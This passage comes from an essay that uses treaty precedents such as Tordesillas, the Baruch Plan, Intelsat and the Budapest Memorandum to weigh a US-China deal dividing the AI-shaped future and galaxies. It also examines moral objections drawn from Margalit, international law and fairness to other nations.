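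No other European power recognised the treaties, according to The Map as History's *The Treaties of Tordesillas 1494 and Saragossa 1529*. Francis I of France joked that the sun shone for him as much as for others, and sent Verrazzano and then Cartier to explore North America. By 1640 the Dutch had driven the Portuguese out of the Moluccas. The treaties also took no account of the people already living in these lands, which is a moral objection to bargains of this kind.

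A division between Washington and Beijing would be vulnerable to outsiders in the same way as long as a third state could build advanced AI. But the two governments might be able to control most of the world's supply of AI chips, whereas Castile and Portugal never controlled the supply of ships.

### The Baruch Plan

On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up its stockpile of about nine. An International Atomic Development Authority would manage or own every dangerous atomic activity, starting with uranium, and would license and inspect the rest.

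Baruch said in his speech (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946) that once the control system was working and punishments were in place, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to make them. He estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but only 12 months if it seized one of the Authority's plants. Punishment therefore had to be quick. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, although the UN Charter gave the Soviet Union such a veto.

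Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, quoted him in a telegram as calling for an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, with detailed arrangements for control to follow.

The order of inspection and disarmament mattered because the process might stop halfway, and each government wanted the other to take that risk. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union might have opened its territory to foreign surveyors and given up its own bomb programme while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States might have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the American offer as intrusive inspections in return for "a pinky promise"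 to disarm eventually.

Baruch proposed to proceed by stages, with the United States releasing more information and control at each one, but it would have kept its bombs until the system was fully working. The two sides might in principle have alternated, with the United States destroying a few bombs for each group of mines that came under international control. But the Americans would still have known how to make a bomb, and the Soviet Union would not. A staged exchange would be harder still with AI, because a government can destroy a bomb in front of witnesses but can't easily prove that it has kept no copy of a model.

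The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on 31 December 1946, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. By early 1947 the plan had effectively failed, according to OSTI's *International Control*, part of an official history of the American bomb project. The United States was demobilising its army while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and would not give up its deterrent without adequate controls.

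The dispute over the order of steps may have hidden a simpler problem. Papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible, or even desirable. Soviet scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. A state that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept terms that would stop it. A Chinese government that thought it could soon match American AI might reason the same way.

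The talks came closest to a division with a proposal for quotas on atomic production. A Soviet draft directive of November 1948 called quotas useless unless the powers first prohibited atomic weapons, so the dispute over which step should come first continued. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the period from 1944 to 1951 and found that radical schemes for control can win broad support, but that the support can be tenuous and cynical.

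The American nuclear monopoly was also too weak to decide a war, since the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of Western Europe. We can therefore learn more from this case about two governments that were both strong enough to refuse a deal than about an offer from a state able to win outright.

### Intelsat

In 1964 the United States shared a strategic technology, communications satellites, by founding Intelsat with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia to own and run a global system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why it chose partners when it could have built the system alone. The Kennedy administration wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly that served only rich countries. It also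 needed other states to accept ground stations and to reserve radio frequencies through an international body in which each country had one vote.

Each member's share of the votes in Intelsat depended on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. The American share started at 60.1%, and the rules kept it above 50.5% as new members joined. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% on top of the American votes, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra share needed fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so Europe could delay these decisions but could not block them alone.

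Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American share at 40%, however much the United States used the system. They also moved management from COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created, to Intelsat itself by 1979.

The other members invested capital and paid for what they used. In return they got satellite service, a return on their investment, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to own their ground stations. Their companies could win contracts if they were competitive on price and quality. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

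The promise of new terms later also persuaded the Europeans. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe could accept a weak position for a few years and then bargain from a stronger one. The United States mainly wanted control of the early decisions. It got the type of satellite it preferred, which stays above one spot on Earth in a high orbit and made ground stations cheaper for poor countries.

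Forethought warns that the same trade may not appeal to a leader whose dominance is growing. If one country's AI were improving faster than everyone else's, a promise to renegotiate in nine years would be worth little to its partners, because by then they would be bargaining from a weaker position and the leader might not need them.

American control of rockets helped hold Intelsat together for a while. From 1965 the US government refused to launch communications satellites outside the Intelsat system. When France and Germany asked it to launch their Symphonie satellite, it insisted that they not use it to compete commercially. Europe responded by developing its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. Dependence on a stronger partner can hold a deal together, but it also gives the weaker partner a reason to end that dependence, as American limits on chip sales now do for China.

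Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables made the organisation less useful to rich countries, and its members privatised it in 2001. By then, the end of the Cold War had also removed much of the original American motive.

Intelsat is a seriously limited model for two AI powers because it was an arrangement among friendly countries. The Soviet Union stayed out of the founding agreements and set up a much smaller system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Satellites also gave their owners money and influence but not the ability to overthrow the other members. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce an Intelsat for AI if one member gained a decisive strategic advantage.

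### The Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. On paper this was the world's third-largest arsenal, but Moscow still controlled the launch codes. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, Ukraine joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum promising to respect its independence and existing borders, not to use force or economic pressure against it, and to consult if questions arose about these promises. The last warheads left for Russia in June 1996.

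Ukraine had wanted binding guarantees, but American negotiators preferred the word "assurances" because "guarantees" would have implied a duty to defend Ukraine, like the one NATO members owe one another. The signatories also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council, but only if Ukraine faced aggression involving nuclear weapons. Russia could veto such action, so the Budapest Memorandum kept the protection for violators that Baruch had wanted to remove.

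In 2014 Russia seized Crimea. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the Budapest Memorandum, but the Russian foreign minister stayed away from the meeting. President Vladimir Putin suggested that a revolution in Kyiv had created a new state with which Russia had no agreement. Russian officials later argued that they had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, although the text plainly covers other kinds of force. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Russia and sent Ukraine weapons, though the memorandum did not require them to do either.

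Under the Budapest Memorandum, Ukraine made its concession once and could not take it back, while Russia had to keep its promise every year afterwards. This is a plain example of a commitment problem. Boris Yeltsin signed the memorandum, and Vladimir Putin, who broke it, came to power five years later.

The parts of the bargain that the other countries could deliver quickly worked better. Under a related agreement, Russia supplied fuel for Ukraine's nuclear power stations in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, and the United States helped pay for dismantling missiles. A weaker AI power might likewise prefer chips now to a promise of galaxies later, although handing over chips would also shift the balance of power.

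People disagree about how much security Ukraine lost by giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep them, because no other deterrent against Russia was reliable. But Ukraine could not launch the missiles without Moscow's codes and would have struggled to maintain the warheads. Keeping them also risked isolating it from the West when it badly needed Western money.

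Russia did not have a decisive strategic advantage over Ukraine or its supporters. Its army failed to take Kyiv in 2022, and it has suffered enormous losses in the war. If a state will break a promise when doing so leads to losses this large, perhaps because its leader expects a quick victory, there is less reason to trust an unenforced promise from a state that could break it safely.

### Leads that did not last, or did not decide

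The stronger side's lead was limited in each of these cases, and the other side kept some means of making trouble.

| Case | The stronger side's lead | What the other side could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tordesillas | little or none overall | attack ships and coasts, or settle across the line |
| Baruch Plan | sole possession of the bomb for four years | threaten Western Europe and build its own bomb |
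| Intelsat | satellites and rockets, the latter until 1979 | refuse ground stations and develop its own rockets |
| Budapest Memorandum | a much larger army and nuclear weapons | fight back with Western support |

The arrangements that lasted longest, Tordesillas and Intelsat, were the ones in which both sides kept gaining from the deal or had little to gain by breaking it. That agrees with the theory, but four famous cases are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in too many other ways, such as religion and the speed of ships.

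The treaty that the United States signed at Fort Laramie in 1868 is a closer parallel for a promise made by a side that later became overwhelmingly stronger. The Sioux and their allies had just fought the US Army hard enough to make it abandon its forts along a trail through their hunting grounds, and the treaty reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. In 1874 an army expedition found gold there. Congress took the hills in 1877, after the army had defeated most of the Sioux who were still fighting. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the government owed compensation for the land, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the hills back.

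## Moral objections to dividing the future

Spain and Portugal divided lands where millions of people already lived, without consulting them. Two powers that divided the reachable universe would decide the fate of far more people, nearly all of them unborn. Making such an agreement could be wrong even if both powers kept it.

### A permanent share for a dictatorship

Suppose China received half of the 20 billion galaxies and settled one planet in each, with as many people as Earth has today. Whoever ruled China would govern ten billion times the present human population. AI police could stop those people from removing their rulers, and the treaty would stop outsiders from helping them. The objection to deals like Plan A runs as follows:

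- A guaranteed share gives control of that share to whoever rules the country, and AI could make their rule permanent.
- Rulers whom nobody can remove will probably treat some of their subjects with great cruelty.
- By signing, the other power helps to establish or protect that rule.
- It is wrong to do this, even for the sake of peace.

The philosopher Avishai Margalit defends the last step at length in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace* (2006). He calls a compromise rotten if it "establishes or maintains a political order based on systematic cruelty and humiliation". By humiliation he means treating people as if they were not human. He thinks governments should make most compromises for peace, including unjust ones, but should refuse a rotten one "come what may", because morality rests on people recognising each other as human.

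The people who suffer from such bargains have rarely agreed to them. Margalit (2009), in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises*, points out that most are made at the expense of a third party. Czechoslovak representatives went to Munich in 1938, but the four powers dividing their country refused to hear them. In a division of the future, the third party would be everyone born in the dictator's share.

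Margalit also rejects asking one generation to suffer so that a later one can live well. Some framers of the US Constitution may have sincerely expected the new union to end slavery, but he argues that people then living had to have a prospect of seeing it end, and that the clause protecting the import of slaves for 20 years pushed this test to its limit. A permanent share for a cruel regime fails the test, though a deal that expired after 20 years might just pass.

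The argument applies to China only if its government is inhuman in Margalit's sense, not just undemocratic. In 2009 he declined to call Iran's clerical rulers inhuman, though he thought they might soon become so. According to Commonweal, he finds a deal with Stalin more acceptable than one with Hitler because the Nazis rejected the idea of a shared humanity altogether. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang may amount to crimes against humanity, which Beijing denies. A permanent treaty would also protect every later government on both sides, and nobody knows what those will be like.

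The best reply compares the deal with what would happen without it. This comparison is irrelevant on the strictest reading of Margalit. Philosophy Now's *Margalit and Limits to Political Compromise* takes him to mean that no political necessity can justify a rotten compromise, and E-International Relations quotes his rule that a state should not compromise with a regime that systematically humiliates its citizens. A government following that rule would have to refuse a deal even if refusing made the regime more likely to control everything.

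Margalit's own lectures are less strict, allowing a rotten compromise if and only if it prevents much worse cruelty and humiliation. When asked in 2009 about inhuman regimes with nuclear weapons, he said a deal might be permissible if the weapons amounted to coercion, meaning a threat that leaves only options worse than the present situation. A rival that may soon be able to overpower everyone puts other states in much the same position.

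Refusing the deal would not guarantee a free future even if the democratic side won, because an American president with the only superintelligence could be as hard to remove as any dictator. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists a lower risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship as one advantage of a joint project over one run by the US government alone.

### A certain half or an even chance of everything

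Suppose somebody wants as few people as possible to live under a certain regime. If the regime has an even chance of winning a race for 20 billion galaxies, it will control 10 billion on average. If it gets half of them by treaty, it will control 10 billion for certain. The treaty leaves the expected number of the regime's subjects unchanged and guarantees that free societies survive somewhere, whereas the race carries a 50% chance that none do.

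If the regime is behind, with a 20% chance of winning, for example, it would control 4 billion galaxies on average without a deal. An equal split would then more than double the expected number of its subjects. The objection is therefore strongest against a generous deal with a dictatorship that is losing.

A treaty could reduce this harm by banning the worst cruelties everywhere, whereas the winner of a race would not have to accept any bans. Suppose a wholly free future is worth 1, ruin is worth 0, and a future wholly under the regime is worth −0.5 without the bans and 0.2 with them. If the regime has a 20% chance of winning and nothing else can go wrong, the race is worth 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The table adds a 10% chance of ruin, which lowers this to 0.63, and gives the largest share that someone with these values should concede to the regime.

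| The regime's chance of winning, barring ruin | Largest share without bans | Largest share with enforced bans |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 97% |
| 20% | 25% | 46% |
| 5% | 11% | 21% |

These values are invented, but the reasoning holds for any values that make rule with bans better than rule without them. The free side should make concessions to get enforced bans, but those concessions should be worth no more than the gap between the two columns.

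Margalit would object that this calculation lets the happiness of people in the free half make up for cruelty in the other half. He allows only a reduction in cruelty to count. By his standard, a plain split at even odds gains nothing, because the expected amount of cruelty stays the same. Effective bans would meet his standard because they would remove the cruelty that makes the compromise rotten.

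Margalit imagines a state that has lost two provinces to an aggressor. One is crowded, and its people suffer under a harsh occupation. The other is nearly empty but holds the nation's most sacred battlefield. He thinks the state may give up even the crowded province forever to secure a lasting peace, but only if the agreement ends the cruelty and humiliation there. He calls such a peace shabby but thinks later generations should still honour it.

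### Who would write the bans

International law recognises a few peremptory norms, rules so basic that no state can exempt itself by agreement, and a treaty that conflicts with one is void. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a body of jurists that advises the UN, adopted a list of examples that includes bans on torture, slavery, genocide and aggression, according to Völkerrechtsblog's *One step forward two steps back*. A 2019 United Nations report had also proposed including the bans on crimes against humanity and apartheid.

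The International Law Commission's list of peremptory norms has a weak foundation. Völkerrechtsblog complains that the commission set out a method for identifying such norms, then ignored it and copied the ones it had named in earlier work. The commission's *Peremptory norms of general international law (Jus cogens)* records that the UN General Assembly postponed considering the text in December 2022. Of the norms listed, governments have disagreed most about the right of peoples to self-determination. That right would also complicate a division of the future, because the peoples of each share could claim a right to govern themselves that neither power intended to grant.

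The United States and China have both ratified the conventions against genocide and torture, so rivals may easily agree on the wording of a moral code. Agreeing on how to interpret it is harder. In 2002, US Justice Department lawyers advised that pain counted as torture only if it was comparable to the pain of organ failure. China has never accepted the power of the UN's torture committee to investigate reports of systematic torture on its territory. Each government has kept the right to judge itself, and a permanent code enforced by outsiders or machines would take that right away.

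A ban on destroying the universe should be the easiest to agree on, because anyone who broke it would die too. A ban on torture would protect only a regime's own subjects, and enforcing it would mean inspecting prisons and data centres. Beijing would see inspections as interference in its internal affairs, and Washington might object almost as strongly. A power might consent in exchange for a bigger share, as in the earlier example of compensating a power for giving up a hated practice.

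Margalit's test also leaves out digital minds, because it rests on shared humanity. A code that covered them would need a definition of digital suffering, and working one out may take advanced AI, according to the supplement to *AI 2040*. If the two governments signed now and let an AI fill in the definition later, neither would know what it had accepted. Requiring both to approve any extension would let either one veto the protection of digital minds. The safest course is probably to lock in the existing bans for humans now and forbid the mass creation of digital minds until the powers agree on how to treat them. That would be a heavy restriction for governments hoping to get rich from AI workers.

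### Who has a right to make the division

Even if the two powers were model democracies, one could object that the galaxies are not theirs to divide. Nobody owns space now, and on many views everybody has an equal claim to it. The United States and China contain about 21% of the world's people, so they cannot give each other what belongs partly to everyone else, to people not yet born and perhaps to conscious AI systems.

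Some American officials deny that there is any common claim to space. The Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race* quotes Scott Pace, who ran the National Space Council under Trump, as saying that outer space is neither a "global commons" nor the "common heritage of mankind". But this does little to justify the two powers' dividing it. If space belongs to nobody, it doesn't belong to them, and they can't become its owners by agreeing to split it, just as two people can't become the owners of an unclaimed ocean by signing a contract with each other.

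Moorhouse's general case for early deals, in his Forethought essay, is that everyone who signs expects to gain and nobody else is hurt. Whether anyone else is hurt depends on what the deal is compared with. Defenders of a division compare it with what would otherwise happen. If one power would otherwise win outright, Brazil loses nothing when two powers split the prize, because it would have got nothing either way. Critics compare the division with what justice requires, and if Brazilians are owed an equal share, they lose almost everything.

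The defenders' comparison is less convincing if the two powers would accept a much better division, and they may. If every country got a share of the 10,000-unit prize in proportion to its population, the United States would get about 400 units and China about 1,700. With logarithmic values and even odds, the race is worth only 100 units to each, so both should prefer this division, even though it gives everybody else 79% of the future. The American government should accept it if its chance of winning the race is below about 65%, and the Chinese government if its chance is below about 81%.

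Two governments with linear values would be willing to give up much less. If they saw a 10% chance that conflict would end in ruin, and otherwise even odds of winning, each would demand 45%, leaving at most a tenth for the rest of the world. Leaders who say they would love to include other countries but cannot are therefore making a claim about their own values.

Other states can bargain as well as appeal to fairness while the powers still need them. Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories are essential for making advanced chips, and a treaty on AI would need many governments' help to stop smuggling. Forethought thinks an international project would be more legitimate than an American one and more likely to produce a formal agreement to share benefits with other countries. Such an agreement, like the two powers' own bargain, is easiest to get before somebody wins.

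Nobody can bargain on behalf of unborn people, and the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) why it is hard to say that an agreement harms them. A different treaty would lead different people to meet and have children, so almost nobody born in a galaxy allotted to China would have existed under any other arrangement. If their lives are worth living, the treaty has not made them worse off. This is a reply to complaints about the size of a share, but it does not excuse lives of torment, which is another reason for universal bans.

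### Agreeing before anyone has had time to reflect

Many people who expect an intelligence explosion think humanity should put off permanent decisions until it understands them. Today's leaders barely know what they would be giving away, and AI may soon help people reason much better about ethics and the uses of distant resources. It seems rash to make an irreversible decision now if better judgement is coming soon.

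Moorhouse treats regret as the main objection to his own proposal and distinguishes two kinds. Someone who insures a house that never burns down has lost money but made no mistake. Someone who sells a claim to a star because she can't think of a use for it, and later thinks of many, reasoned badly when she sold it. Societies guard against the second kind of regret when they stop children from taking on debt or getting tattoos. If AI did most of the work, the damage could be permanent, because people could no longer earn back what they had signed away.

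If governments wait, the gain from a deal shrinks as the odds become known, and the deal may also become less fair. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they would hold in it, and Harsanyi had used a similar idea before him. People who don't know their position have a reason to choose rules that are good for everyone. Moorhouse thinks two governments that don't know which of them will win are in a partly similar situation, and that once they know, threats will decide the terms. He admits that the comparison is imperfect. The American and Chinese governments already know that they are the two strongest contenders, and other governments, such as Brazil's, know that they are not.

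Waiting keeps the future open only if nobody takes control in the meantime. If the powers put off settling their shares until they have reflected, and one gains a decisive strategic advantage first, any further reflection will be up to that power. The case for delay is therefore much stronger if AI development is also paused.

As explained earlier, expiry dates weaken an agreement between great powers, and so do clauses that let a future AI cancel it. Moorhouse also suggests testing whether people understand a deal before they enter it, which might work for citizens but probably not for presidents. His proposal to cap what anyone can commit early, at perhaps 10% of their eventual claim, looks more useful.

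A cap could preserve much of the gain when applied to states. Suppose the two powers divide only a tenth of the 10,000 units now, at 500 each, and remain free to compete for the rest. The winner gets 9,500 in total and the loser keeps 500. At even odds and with logarithmic values, this is worth about 2,180 guaranteed units to each side, compared with 100 for an unrestricted race and 5,000 for a full division. The small deal works because it spares the loser the worst outcome, but only if the winner honours it.

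Moorhouse would also allow early deals to settle who owns resources but not how the owners use them. A power could then secure its share now and spend a century deciding what to do with it. This answers the objection well for a society whose members can debate and change their minds, but poorly for a dictatorship, where one person does the reflecting.

Margalit argues that a promise made for the sake of permanent peace has more force than an ordinary one, and so might bind later generations, because nobody wants to live in a world where every peace is only a ceasefire. But he had in mind a people giving up a claim to some territory. It is much less clear that a few officials could bind everyone who will ever live to a division of nearly everything. The case for acting early is strongest for guaranteeing modest minimum shares and weakest for setting detailed rules about how people should live.

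### What several systems would preserve

A single winner with mistaken values could impose them everywhere, and nobody could leave. Moorhouse thinks this gives anyone unsure about ethics a reason to prefer a division, whichever side they are on. With two systems, people can compare them, and those who see a better life next door can demand it or move there. About three million people left East Germany for the West before 1961, when the East German government built a wall to stop others from leaving.

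The wall also shows how easily a regime can remove this benefit. A treaty could give everyone the right to move to the other power's territory, but a government that feared an exodus would resist that clause more than any ban on torture. The right would also be less useful farther from the border, and someone born in a galaxy millions of light-years away could never get there. People would have to choose sides before the ships left, and their descendants would be bound by that choice.

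A division also hedges against one power being badly wrong. Suppose each power has a 30% chance of building a society with terrible values, independently of the other. With one winner, there is a 30% chance of losing the whole future. With an equal division, there is a 9% chance of losing all of it and a 42% chance of losing half, so the average loss is still 30%. The hedge is valuable to people who care especially that something good survives, or who expect the better society to persuade or trade with the worse one. But the two governments may share the same errors, such as an obsession with national greatness, which would keep the chance of losing everything close to 30%.

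### More regions, more chances of disaster

In the same example, the chance that at least one power goes wrong rises from 30% to 51%. That matters a lot if one society's mistake can destroy the others. Forethought's article on guards for probes draws on a catalogue of such dangers by the researcher Jordan Stone, including false vacuum decay, strange matter (a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact), and self-copying machines that hunt down other colonies. All are speculative, and physics may rule some out.

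The argument assumes that some regions will be powerful enough to cause such a disaster, that there will be very many regions, and that they will decide independently. If each of 20 billion galaxies had a one-in-a-billion chance of ever causing one, the expected number of disasters would be 20, and the chance of avoiding them all would be about one in 500 million. To keep the total risk below 1%, each galaxy's chance would have to be under one in 2 trillion. Forethought calls it "a statistical inevitability" that some colonies will go badly wrong, though the expansion of the universe would stop the damage from reaching every galaxy.

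Cruelty, by contrast, doesn't spread by itself. If every region has a 1% chance of turning cruel, about 1% of the future will be cruel on average, whether there is one region or a billion. Having many regions makes some cruelty almost certain and cruelty everywhere almost impossible. This gives anyone who cares about total suffering no reason to prefer a single ruler, unless that ruler is less likely than average to be cruel.

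Settling space creates most of the danger from disasters that spread, and dividing it adds much less. A single winner that settled 20 billion galaxies would also have colonies too far apart to control, and their values could drift over millions of years. Two powers make this only slightly worse if each sends out colonies with the same values and safeguards. Colonies run by copies of one AI would tend to make the same choices, which might reduce the number of independent gambles from billions to a handful, but they would also share that AI's flaws.

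Dividing the future would make it harder to put off settling other galaxies until the dangers are known. A lone winner could decide to wait, while two powers would have to agree on a rule for launches. But a power that has been promised half the galaxies has much less reason to launch early than one that expects to keep only what it reaches first.
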